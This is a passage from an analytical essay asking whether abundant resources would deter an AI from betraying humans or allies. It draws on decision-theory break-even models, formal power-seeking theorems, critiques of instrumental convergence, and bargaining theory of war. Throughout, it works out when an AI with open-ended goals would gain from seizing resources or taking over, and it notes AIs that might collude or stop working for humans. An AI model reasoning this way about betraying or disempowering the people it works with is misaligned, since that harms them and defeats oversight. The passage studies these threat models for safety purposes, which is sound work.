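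Exponential utility, the kind in the $394 example, avoids this weakness because an agent with it accepts the same bets at any level of wealth. This is one reason Thornley and MacAskill prefer it. Exponential utility also makes the agent's choices easier to train, because trainers don't need to know how rich the AI thinks it is.

### When success is certain

All these calculations assume some risk of failure. If betrayal is certain to succeed and has no other downside, the agent only has to compare *U*(*R*) with *U*(*R*/2). For an open-ended goal, *U*(*R*) is larger by definition, so the agent does better by betraying its ally however large the stock is. The survival-seeker with 1,000*k* would gain only 0.0005 in survival probability by taking its ally's half, but it would risk nothing by doing so. It would have no reason to betray its ally only if it had a satiable goal that its own share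 already fulfilled, or if it cared about the ally or about keeping promises.

Thornley and MacAskill accept that payments would not restrain an AI that was nearly sure of winning. They hope payments would restrain earlier, weaker systems, which might include the same AI earlier in training. Such an AI would have to consider that an apparent chance to take over might be a test, or that somebody might be watching. Shulman made the related point in 2010 that an AI that is unsure whether it can win is less likely to succeed and has less motive to try.

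Sharing can be risky too. If the agent expects to keep its half only with probability *q*, the break-even probability of winning a fight becomes *q* × *U*(*R*/2)/*U*(*R*). For the survival-seeker with plentiful resources, the ratio is almost 1, so it gains from betrayal roughly when it is more likely to win a fight than to keep its share in peace. With *q* at 0.9, a 91% chance of winning is enough. Doubling the stock again would barely change this threshold, but a more trustworthy ally would raise it.

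### One insatiable preference among many

A real AI might want many things, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a single open-ended desire would leave it wanting more, even if the others were easy to satisfy. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the desire for oxygen with the desire to make the world better. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but nobody on land hoards oxygen canisters. The desire to improve the world has no such stopping point, so a person with both desires is insatiable overall.

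An AI with many strange goals might meet nearly all of them with the output of one nuclear power station. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if a single preference remained unsatisfied, the AI would prefer to spend the rest of the universe's resources on it. They add that an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could keep checking the colour, as Bostrom's agent keeps checking its 32 paperclips, or guard the car until the end of time.

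This is correct as a claim about what the AI would like to have. If one part of a utility function keeps rising and the others are flat, the sum keeps rising. But it doesn't follow that the AI would take a serious risk to get more, since the satisfied preferences still count when the AI considers what it could lose.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 essay by Alex Mallen, considers an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Mallen worries that satisfying the easy motives would leave the ambitious ones to determine its behaviour, much as well-fed opponents of a regime have more time to organise a rebellion. But he notes that the easy motives would make this AI much more afraid of getting caught than a purely ambitious one.

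The break-even model can quantify that fear. Suppose the AI's half of the stock fully satisfies its modest preferences, which have a weight of 0.9. Its ambitious preference has a weight of 0.1 and is satisfied in proportion to the AI's share of the stock. Keeping the peace gives the AI 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, and taking everything would give it 1. It therefore needs a 95% chance of success to break even, compared with 50% for an AI that has only the ambitious preference. If the ambitious preference has a weight of 0.01, the AI needs a 99.5% chance.

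This works only if failing would deprive the AI of the things that satisfy it. If it received them whatever it did, they would no longer affect the comparison, and the break-even probability would return to 0.5. Mallen therefore proposes that developers satisfy preferences that take few resources to satisfy, but only as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously.

A fixed weight of 0.1 on a share of the stock also has a problem, because it means that each galaxy counts for less when there are more galaxies. An AI that wants paperclips might instead value each one equally, however many it could make. Suppose the AI's other preferences can all be satisfied with *k* units, and satisfying them is worth 1. Every *k* units spent on paperclips adds 0.01, and for simplicity the first *k* units count towards paperclips too. With a stock of 10*k*, half is worth 1.05 and the whole is worth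 1.10, so the break-even probability is 0.95. With 1,000*k*, the values are 6 and 11, and the probability falls to 0.55. With a million *k*, it is almost exactly 0.5, because paperclips account for nearly all of the value.

So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that abundance makes a preference more dangerous if it has no ceiling and its value rises in proportion to resources. But if the ambitious 10% in Mallen's example were a wish to survive, of the kind calculated above, it would have a ceiling, and the AI with a half share of 1,000*k* would accept only about a one in 20,000 risk of failure. Making sure that a car is red, or guarding it forever, is a goal about a probability and therefore has a ceiling too. Several of the ways Yudkowsky and Soares say a preference could become insatiable may therefore create only a very weak temptation.

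Even a weak temptation could be enough for the superintelligence they have in mind to betray humanity, because it would face little risk. They grant that leaving humanity alone would require only a small sacrifice from it, but point out that "it wouldn't be free either". They add that a satiable goal can be enormous. If an AI needs an entire galaxy to be satisfied and shares only one with humanity, then *R* = *k*, and its satiable goal gives it little reason for restraint. An AI that wanted only a few solar systems might still strip the Earth first, because that is where it would already be.

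### How current AI systems treat larger stakes

Experiments give some indication of which utility functions language models act on. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models hypothetical choices between a gamble and a guaranteed amount. One gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability. An agent with linear utility would swap it for any guaranteed amount above 10 tokens. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 would swap it for about 7.6 tokens, while the newer GPT-5.6 was very close to risk-neutral. The researchers think newer models are more likely to just calculate the average payoff and choose the larger number. An agent that treated an ally's resources this way would be the linear agent in the betrayal model, with a break-even probability of 0.5 at every scale.

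In another experiment, however, four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes grew. The gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. At $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol would give up about 8% of the average value to avoid the gamble, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 about 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 24%. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every stake.

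The curves in the break-even model predict comparable figures. If the payoff were all the agent had, it would give up nothing to avoid this gamble under linear utility, 7% under square-root utility, 13% under log utility, and 25% under the survival curve. At the highest stakes, the four models' caution ranged from roughly the square-root level to roughly the survival-curve level. None of these curves fits any of the four models over the whole range, because each curve predicts the same percentage at $10 as at $10 million.

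Mikaelson and colleagues also told models that their tokens would determine how many extra GPU cores they or another AI received, or how much money a person received. Most of the models that responded became more cautious, but GPT-5.6 didn't respond. This is modest evidence against the idea that current models value resources linearly in every setting. But the choices were hypothetical and used only even odds, and the researchers did not separate a dislike of risk from a belief that large sums are less useful. They also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model behaves as an agent.

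Developers may be able to choose an AI's utility curve. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of an AI character with the exponential utility function that Thornley and MacAskill recommend, then trained four open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families to act like that character. The training included no multiple-choice gambles with numerical probabilities, yet the models became more cautious on a test of such gambles, including some with astronomically large payoffs. The caution also carried over to gambles over GPU hours, most clearly in the Gemma models.

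When the researchers changed the form of the test, for example by having the model act through a software tool, the best Qwen models chose the intended option at least 90% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for those trained directly on the original test. For Gemma, the directly trained models did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too risk-averse, turning down favourable bets that it should have accepted under the target function. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which was unintended.

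Even if a model passed every such test, it would have shown caution only in gambles its developers could safely offer. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge a "huge gulf" between bets of $100,000 and a real opportunity to take over the world, where the shape of the model's utility curve would matter most.

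## A mathematical proof that agents take cheap resources, and what it assumes

If an attack on an ally is certain to succeed and has no downside, an agent with an open-ended goal gains from it however large the stock of resources is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) proved a more general result in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They wanted to formalize Omohundro's and Bostrom's claims about resources, and they admitted that readers who already found those claims obvious would find the theorems trivial. The proofs are short, but they are useful because all their assumptions must be explicit, so readers can check where the amount of resources matters.

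### Regions, resources and lunches

The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions. Suppose these are a factory that the agent runs, an unused quarry, and a village where its allies live. Each region is in some state, and at every time step the agent chooses an action for each one. It might run the machines in the factory, dig in the quarry, and do nothing in the village. A region's next state depends only on its current state and on what the agent does there.

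The agent also has a pool of resources, such as energy, materials or technology, which it divides among the regions. The resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there. For example, it can't run the machines without fuel. An action may use up resources, return them to the pool or add new ones to it. Regions affect one another only through this pool, as when coal from the quarry powers the factory.

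The agent's utility is the sum of separate utilities for the final states of the regions:

*U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ.

The agent picks a plan with the highest total utility from those it could carry out. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region gives it the same utility. An agent that cares only about the factory's output assigns the same utility to a thriving village and an empty one, so anything it does in the village is only a means to something else.

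A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources it used and at least one action also produces new ones. Digging up coal with a shovel that survives is a cheap lunch. A "free lunch", such as picking up coal by hand, needs no resources to start with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave the example of solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter than this example because each step has to return at least what it used. A war that burned fuel for many steps before capturing a larger supply would therefore not count as a cheap lunch.

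### The three theorems

Let region *i* be the allies' village. Suppose the agent is indifferent to the village and has an optimal plan. Suppose also that there is a cheap lunch in the village that needs only resources the plan leaves spare. Then, by Theorem 1, at least one optimal plan takes new resources from the village. Adding the lunch to the original plan doesn't disturb the other regions, and the agent is indifferent to the village, so its total utility stays the same. But a plan that leaves the village alone may also be optimal.

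Theorem 2 gives conditions under which every optimal plan takes something. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any new resources from the village. Let *b* be a plan for those other regions that needs extra resources, and suppose that a cheap lunch in the village can supply them while using only what *b* leaves spare. If the agent is indifferent to the village and

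*U*(*b*) > *u*,

then every optimal plan takes new resources from the village.

Suppose the agent can make 100 goods without the village's coal and 103 with it, and each good is worth 1. The village is worth a fixed amount to the agent, say 5, whatever happens there. A plan that takes nothing from the village is worth at most 100 + 5 = 105, while the plan that uses the coal is worth 103 + 5 = 108, so taking nothing can't be optimal. The proof works the same way for any numbers, as long as the coal improves the outcome at all.

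Theorem 3 covers agents that care about the village to some extent. Let Δ*U*ᵢ be the difference in the agent's utility between the best and worst states the village could be in. If

*U*(*b*) > *u* + Δ*U*ᵢ,

every optimal plan still takes new resources from the village. An agent to which the state of the village matters by at most 2 will take coal that is worth 3. If the village could matter by 10, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent's choice depends on how much damage taking the coal would do.

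Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that the agent will make some use of the village, but none of the theorems proves that it will betray anyone. Any action that brings in a new resource, including buying coal from the villagers, satisfies the conclusion of Theorem 2. Whether the agent trades or plunders depends on which serves its goal better.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrated the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the bit into an X and gives the agent one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region, so the agent is indifferent to a region with a weight of zero.

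Suppose that regions have four bits and the agent starts with no energy. Its home region is 0000, with weight 1, and the allies' region is 1010, with weight 0. Using only its own region, the agent can burn two of its zeros and use the energy to change the other two into 1s. If it burns all four of the allies' bits instead, it can change all four zeros. Its utility is then 4 instead of 2, so the condition of Theorem 2 holds. Burning only three of the allies' bits would give it at most 3, so it burns all four.

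If the home region is 1110, however, only one zero is left to change. The agent needs one of the allies' bits to change it and has no use for the other three.

The paper's general result has a condition that reflects this difference: the other regions must contain at least *m* zeros, so that the agent has at least as many uses for energy as there are bits in the allies' region. Every optimal plan then burns all the bits in the allies' region, to which the agent is indifferent, or all but one. The exception can arise with five zeros, where burning three of the allies' bits and one of the agent's own zeros works as well as burning all four of the allies' bits.

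The result also assumes that the agent cares about every region except that one, so there is no unclaimed fuel. Suppose we add 250 regions that nobody owns and the agent doesn't care about, with 1,000 usable bits in total. The agent can now burn four unclaimed bits to change its home region from 0000 to 1111 without touching its allies' region. Its best result is 4 with or without the allies' region, so *U*(*b*) is no longer greater than *u*, and Theorem 2 doesn't apply.

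But if the agent has 500 home regions full of zeros, 1,000 unclaimed bits are not enough. Without its allies' bits, it does best by burning all the unclaimed bits and 500 of its own 2,000 zeros, then changing the remaining 1,500. With the allies' four bits, it could change 1,502. This improvement of about 0.13% is enough for Theorem 2, and every optimal plan burns all four.

| Zeros at home | Unclaimed bits | Most 1s without the allies' bits | Most 1s with them | Allies' bits needed |
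|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 (home is 1110) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,502 | 4 |

### Which premise the proof needs

The two premises of the betrayal argument both enter the proof through the condition *U*(*b*) > *u*. An open-ended goal guarantees this condition, provided the allies have resources of a kind the agent can use. With a satiable goal, the condition holds only if the agent can't complete the goal with its own resources and unclaimed ones. The proof doesn't require absolute scarcity. If taking the resources requires little of the agent, an open-ended goal is enough to give it a motive, even in a universe with abundant resources.

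Abundant resources remove the motive of an agent with a satiable goal to take from its allies, but they don't give it a reason to leave its allies alone. In the third row of the table, the agent could burn the allies' bits instead of unclaimed ones and do equally well. By Theorem 1, some of its optimal plans involve taking from the allies, and the model gives no basis for choosing between optimal plans. In practice, even a small disadvantage to taking the allies' bits would be enough for the agent to leave them alone.

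Even a small benefit would lead an otherwise indifferent agent to take more resources. The Bit Universe contains no uncertainty, so an agent that has its four 1s knows that it has finished. Bostrom's agent can never be quite sure that it has 32 paperclips, so it would still have a use for more resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also considered Herbert Simon's proposal for agents that accept any plan above some threshold of utility. They doubted that this would be safe, because one way to pass the threshold is to build another powerful agent that pursues the goal without such limits.

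Allies can also lose out when the agent cares about their region but wants it in a different state. Suppose the allies like their region to be 1010, and the agent gives that region a positive weight. It will then try to turn the zeros into ones. A large supply of unclaimed energy doesn't help the allies here, since it only lets the agent rewrite their region without burning any part of that region.

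### Tipler's objection from abundance

In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2015) argued that AIs would have no reason to fight humans because there is so much room elsewhere. Humans are adapted to a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, whereas AIs could live in space. He predicted that AIs would leave the Earth "and never look back" because they would have the entire universe to expand into. He compared this to how almost all humans left the East African Rift Valley, where they originated.

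The comparison is not very reassuring, because Tipler said the valley is now a terrible desert, while the Earth still has plenty that an AI could use. He also thought that AIs might take other planets apart, and it isn't clear why an AI that had a use for Mars's material wouldn't also have a use for Earth's. He argued separately that AIs would be "born" with a non-violent scientific attitude, but that is a claim about their goals and would apply even if space were crowded.

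Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that an agent could use the far greater energy elsewhere and strip the Earth as well. They accepted that it might find it easier to cool computers in space or to collect sunlight in the asteroid belt. But anyone who expects it to leave the Earth alone has to argue that stripping the biosphere would use more resources than it yielded, which they thought implausible given the energy in sunlight and living matter.

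This reply applies to an agent with an open-ended goal, such as the one with 2,000 zeros, but not to the agent with four zeros and 1,000 unclaimed bits, which has no use for more. So Tipler's conclusion could be true of AIs with goals that limited resources can satisfy. But he expected AIs to spread throughout the universe, and an AI that does this probably has a goal that more resources would always help it achieve.

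The model also makes it unusually easy for the agent to strip the Earth in addition to other regions. The agent acts in every region at once and cares only about the final state, so work on the Earth never delays work in the asteroid belt. A real agent with a limited number of machines might send them first to wherever they would collect the most. That could delay the loss of the Earth's resources for a long time, although an agent with an open-ended goal would still have a use for those resources later.

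### Trade and force

Other writers had argued that AIs would behave well because cooperation is also useful. J. Storrs Hall expected them to act ethically in order to gain from trade, and Mark Waser thought that agents with many different goals would want to cooperate. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agreed that cooperation is useful but thought the benefit would be temporary, because an agent that doesn't care about the human region trades with it only while trade is the best way to get resources from it. They thought it was reasonable to expect such trade if the machine is not much more powerful than all of humanity together. An agent with a decisive advantage might instead cover the land with robotic laboratories, with little regard for whether people could still live there.

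This prediction is not one of the three theorems, but it follows from the assumption that the agent chooses the best available plan. Suppose the village sells the agent 2 units of coal per step for ten steps, and the agent could at any point seize a store of 15 units, which would end the trade. Trading for all ten steps brings in 20 units, more than the 15 from seizing the store immediately. Trading for nine steps and seizing the store in the tenth brings in 33. If the agent always has a use for more coal, it will trade to the end only if the net gain from seizing the store is less than the 2 units from the last sale.

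Villagers who saw this coming might hide the coal or stop trading. The model can include such a response only if someone specifies in advance how the village reacts to each action. It doesn't represent the allies as agents who try to predict what the main agent will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their model can deal with other agents only by assuming that the main agent can somehow predict the results of its actions.

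Because the regions are independent, plundering the village also can't change how a second village in another region behaves. In reality, allies talk to each other, and an agent that betrays one may lose the rest. The model doesn't naturally include the agent's fear of attack either, since it places the agent outside the world. Representing the agent's death requires an artificial rule, such as one that removes all its useful actions once some region enters a certain state.

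Two further assumptions limit the results. All the sets in the model are finite, so the theorems don't show what an agent would do with infinite resources. The agent is also nearly omniscient, in that it always finds the best plan and knows what each action will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued that a less capable agent would probably strip the same regions "if it could figure out how to do so", but did not show when it would.

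### From useful resources to catastrophe

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that results like these are much too weak to support the case for AI catastrophe. He points out that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts that many agents will pursue things like resources because they are useful. Predicting catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

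Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the terms of Theorem 3, his Δ*U*ᵢ is too large. The theorem doesn't determine how large Δ*U*ᵢ will be for an AI.

Theorems 1 and 2 avoid this question by assuming indifference, and Thorstad finds them plausible but unsurprising. He gives the example that he doesn't care about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. Theorem 3 applies to agents that care, but he thinks it makes plausible only that such an agent will sometimes move resources from one place to another, as most people and governments do. It doesn't follow that the agent will meet an opportunity large enough to disempower humanity and consider it worth taking.

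He also suggests several remedies. One is to give the human region a large weight, since designers choose the weights in the Bit Universe. Resources would then flow into the region. This answers the worry about plunder, but the agent would still turn 1010 into 1111. To prevent that, the designers would have to make the agent value what the people in the region want, which is harder than choosing a large weight.

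Thorstad's other suggestions include bounded utility and risk aversion. Neither would change much in this model if designers just applied it to the agent's total utility. The model has no risk, and bounding total utility with a limit it approaches but never reaches doesn't change how the agent ranks its plans.

A ceiling does make a difference if it applies only to the agent's own goal and concern for the ally counts separately. For example, the survival-seeker with 1,000 times the minimum it needs would raise its survival probability by only about 0.0005 if it took its ally's equal share. If it values leaving the ally unharmed at even 0.001 on the same scale, it won't take the share, even though taking it carries no risk. If both shares were a thousand times larger, the gain would be a thousand times smaller, and the same concern would outweigh it by a wider margin.

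An agent with linear utility does the opposite. If each unit is worth 1 to it and it values the ally at 5,000, it leaves a share of 1,000 units alone but takes a share of a million. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls this kind of problem "rapid swamping", in which the agent can achieve enough of some other goal to outweigh everything it would lose by disempowering humanity.

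Thorstad sees little reason to expect misalignment this severe. An AI that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but hardly a threat. He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence that such systems don't interpret instructions as crudely as in older thought experiments. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had the power to act, since a system can know the right answer without caring about it. Most of the 2026 paper criticises a later theorem about POWER, a formal measure of how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals.

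### A more general version

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney agrees that the 2016 theorems give only limited support to instrumental convergence, partly because they assume a world of separate regions with particular rules for resources. But he thinks the idea is partly right, and he proves a version that doesn't assume regions. He imagines an agent whose utility function is drawn at random, without favouring any outcome, and defines power as the range of probabilities the agent can give to different outcomes.

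Suppose there are three possible outcomes. A poor agent can give any one of them a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. With more money, it could give its favourite 60% and the others 20% each. Almost any randomly chosen agent would prefer to have the money, and would accept at least a small risk or sacrifice to get it. The only exceptions are agents that value all three outcomes equally. Tarsney says that all-purpose resources such as energy and computing power can improve an agent's odds in the same way, though he admits that this claim is heavily idealised.

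His proof doesn't cover an agent that can already make its favourite outcome certain, because more money can't raise a probability above 100%. An agent with a satiable goal and plentiful resources might be in that position, but not if it can always become slightly more certain of getting that outcome.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it give any one outcome a 25% chance and leaves the rest at about 8.3% each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the others equally prefers the first option, which guarantees it something it likes. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives that outcome a 25% chance instead of about 11%.

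An agent that betrays an ally often gains the ally's resources but may lose the ally's skills and protection and the trust of others. When betrayal and loyalty each offer something the other doesn't, the usefulness of resources doesn't predict which the agent will choose. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence may reveal little about AIs in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. It is more informative about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. Such power would tempt most agents unless their prospects were already very good or getting it required great sacrifices.

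### What a defender can reply

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote that their model does not show that powerful AI systems are necessarily dangerous. They concluded that developers should either avoid building powerful agents that maximise a utility function, or give them the right one. Much of Thorstad's criticism is compatible with this. He disagrees with them mainly about how hard it would be to give an AI suitable goals, which the theorems don't address.

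A defender can also say that the argument doesn't have to apply to every AI. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". This is a fair reply to anyone who demands proof of catastrophe before taking precautions, but it doesn't establish how likely that agent is to seek power.

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more specific defence of instrumental convergence, conceding that he had left the idea too vague in some of his earlier work. He compares an AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative, taking into account the plan's chance of success, how bad failure would be, and any reluctance the AI has about what it would need to do. If the AI could take over the world very easily and by many different routes, it would hardly need to worry about failure, and it could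 probably find a route that avoided whatever it was reluctant to do. Taking over would then need to be only slightly better than the alternative for the AI to choose it.

Those are roughly the conditions under which an AI could take its allies' resources while using few of its own. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that a superintelligent AI would be in this position. He doesn't find it obvious, because other AIs only somewhat weaker would already exist, and people could use them to guard against it. He adds that this protection could fail if the AIs joined forces, or if each simply stopped working for humans.

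## Bargaining, broken promises and fear between allies

Allies who expect a betrayal can often offer the other side more, threaten to fight, or attack first. Political scientists have studied these choices for decades, because no higher authority can force countries to keep their agreements.

### The puzzle of costly wars

The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, began from the fact that fighting destroys things. Two sides that go to war over resources have less to divide afterwards, so some peaceful division should leave both better off than war would. He asked why rational leaders don't always find it.

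In his example, two people are dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each person. Both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, such as $31 and $69.

More generally, let *V* be the stock that A and B want, *p* A's chance of winning a fight, and *a* and *b* their costs of fighting. If utility is linear, A expects *pV* − *a* from a fight and B expects (1 − *p*)*V* − *b*. Both prefer peace if A's share of the stock is between

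*p* − *a/V* and *p* + *b/V*.

This interval is the bargaining range. It exists even if both parties have open-ended goals and want the entire stock. Relative scarcity puts their interests in conflict, but it doesn't explain why they would fight.

The table shows what happens to the range as the stock grows, if A has a 60% chance of winning.

| Stock | Cost of fighting to each side | Shares for A that both prefer to a fight | Width of the range in units |
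|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.599 to 0.601 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 2,000 |

A larger stock leaves a much narrower range of acceptable shares if the cost of fighting stays the same, but the range doesn't narrow if that cost grows in proportion to the stock. A war that wrecks the disputed power stations costs more when there are more of them, but an AI that could seize them by hacking might face about the same cost for a thousand as for ten.

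Diminishing returns widen the range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting. With square-root utility, A would accept as little as 36% of the stock and B would let A have as much as 84%, even if fighting wasted nothing. The effect is much stronger for the survival-seeker in the break-even model. If the stock is a million times its minimum, it would rather have 2.5 times that minimum for certain than a 60% chance of the whole stock.

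### Misjudgement and bluffing

A deal can fail if the parties disagree about who would win. If both people in Fearon's example are sure of victory, each expects $80 from a fight, and no division of $100 can give both of them that much. A deal is still possible if their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by no more than (*a* + *b*)/*V*. With costs of 10 each, that limit is 20 percentage points if the stock is 100, but only 0.2 points if it is 10,000. A larger prize therefore makes small mistakes more likely to prevent a deal, unless the costs of fighting also rise.

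Rational parties could compare what they know and agree on each side's odds of winning. Fearon argued that they often don't because each has reasons to mislead the other. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once, and he had much better intelligence about the Russian forces than they had about his. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had told them how good its army was, and explaining its plan of attack would have helped them defeat that army.

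The parties can also agree about the odds and still fight, if one of them doesn't know how much a war would hurt the other. Suppose that A and B each have an even chance of winning 100 units, and that a fight would cost A 5 units. It would cost B either 5 or 30, and A thinks these are equally likely. If A demands 55 units, B will accept in either case. If A demands 80, B will accept only if its cost is 30. Otherwise they will fight, which is worth 45 to A. The larger demand is worth an average of 62.5 to A, so A makes it and accepts an even chance of war.

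B can't prevent this by announcing that its cost is only 5, since it would say the same if its cost were 30. To be believed, it has to do something that a party less willing to fight would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and that can itself make war more likely. A larger stock doesn't help either. With 10,000 units at stake and the same costs, A still gains 7.5 units on average by making the riskier demand.

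### Evidence from Colombia

The civil war in Colombia gives some idea of what happens when a prize becomes more valuable. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) examined how changes in world commodity prices affected violence in different parts of the country. They expected higher wages to reduce violence because people give up more when they leave work to fight, which they called the opportunity cost effect. They also expected violence to increase when there was more income that armed groups could seize, which they called the rapacity effect.

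Coffee and oil are Colombia's two largest exports. When coffee prices fell sharply in the 1990s, wages fell and violence rose in municipalities that grew more coffee, relative to the others. When oil prices rose, local government revenue and violence both rose in the oil region. Dube and Vargas found the same pattern in six other agricultural and natural-resource sectors.

A fall in coffee prices and a rise in oil prices change the bargaining range in the same direction, because both make *a/V* smaller. Cheaper coffee lowers the cost of fighting (*a*), and more expensive oil raises the value of the prize (*V*).

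The study is good evidence against the idea that greater wealth always brings peace. It is weaker evidence about AI, because it concerns people in a country already at war, and because higher oil prices made the existing oil more valuable without increasing the amount of it. But the distinction between wages and oil revenue probably matters for AI too, because an AI, like an armed group, could seize an ally's possessions more easily than its skilled work.

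### Prizes that nobody can divide

Some prizes don't seem to allow compromise. Fearon mentions that a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War. But he doubts that indivisible goods explain many wars, since the parties can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

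Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that a war over a throne is already a kind of lottery, but a very destructive one. If side A would win the war with probability 0.6, both sides would do better with a lottery that gives A the throne with the same probability and does no damage. But the loser might refuse to accept the result.

The two survivors on the raft with one ration between them also have this problem. They could draw lots, but the loser would then expect to starve and have little to lose by breaking the agreement. Absolute scarcity therefore makes promises especially unreliable. With ten rations, neither survivor would have to promise to accept starvation.

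### Promises that a growing ally can't make

Powell regarded the dispute over an indivisible prize as a kind of commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both parties but one of them can't be trusted to keep it later. Such problems can cause war even when both sides know everything about each other.

Suppose that people and an AI divide 1 unit of resources this year and another unit next year. If they fight this year, people win with probability 0.9, and the winner gets both years' resources. If they fight next year, people win with probability only 0.2, because the AI will have improved. A fight in either year leaves each side 0.1 units worse off.

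People expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 from fighting now. The AI can offer them at most the whole unit this year. Next year it could get 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so it won't accept less, which leaves at most 0.3 for people. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 to them, and they attack because they expect more from fighting.

The AI would also prefer to avoid this war, because it expects to get only 0.1 from it. If it could commit to giving people 0.75 next year, they would get 1.75 in total and it would keep 0.25, so both would be better off. But next year it would have no reason to keep that promise, and people know this now.

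Powell derived a general condition for such breakdowns. The two sides fight if the amount the growing side can secure by force rises by more than peace would save. Here that amount rises from 0.1 to 0.7, while peace saves only the 0.2 the two sides would spend on fighting. If people's chance of winning fell to 0.6 instead of 0.2, the AI could just barely offer them enough to avoid a fight. Large, rapid shifts in power are therefore more dangerous than small or gradual ones.

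Here the declining side attacks. Fearon pointed out that it may fear the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no later attack. An AI with an open-ended goal might therefore never need to start a war, because it could keep asking for more as its power grew, and people would have to agree.

In this example, people still expect more from fighting than from peace if the stock and the cost of fighting grow in proportion. With 1,000 units a year and a cost of 100, they expect 1,700 from fighting and at most 1,300 from peace. If the stock grew to 1,000 units a year but the cost stayed at 0.1, the gap would be wider, with about 1,800 from fighting and at most about 1,200 from peace.

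Satiable goals can remove the motive for war over resources. Suppose that one unit of resources is available each year, and people and the AI can each use only 0.3. The AI then has no use for the other 0.7 however strong it becomes, so people have no reason to attack it over resources. If each needed 0.7 units, one unit a year would be too little for both and the motive could return, but two units a year would remove it. Abundance removes the motive only if both goals are satiable. If only people were easily satisfied, an AI that wanted everything could still take so much that fighting was barely worse for people than giving in.

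Peace can also be expensive. Powell notes that countries have to keep paying for the forces that deter an attack, and may prefer one war to that permanent expense. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

The same could be true of allies who don't trust each other. Suppose an AI receives 10 units a year and uses 3 of them to guard against its ally, which leaves 7. If it could destroy the ally with a probability of 0.8, and would lose everything if it failed, it could expect 8 units a year without taking anything the ally owned. If the war used up 10 units, the extra unit a year would make up for them in ten years. But if 7 units a year fulfilled the AI's goal, it would have no use for the extra unit and so no such reason to attack.

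### Fear in the midst of plenty

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes named three main causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, "diffidence" (distrust) makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack for reputation. The betrayal argument is mainly about competition. But Hobbes thought even people who would be content with little might have to attack others, because some of their neighbours enjoy conquest and defence alone would eventually fail.

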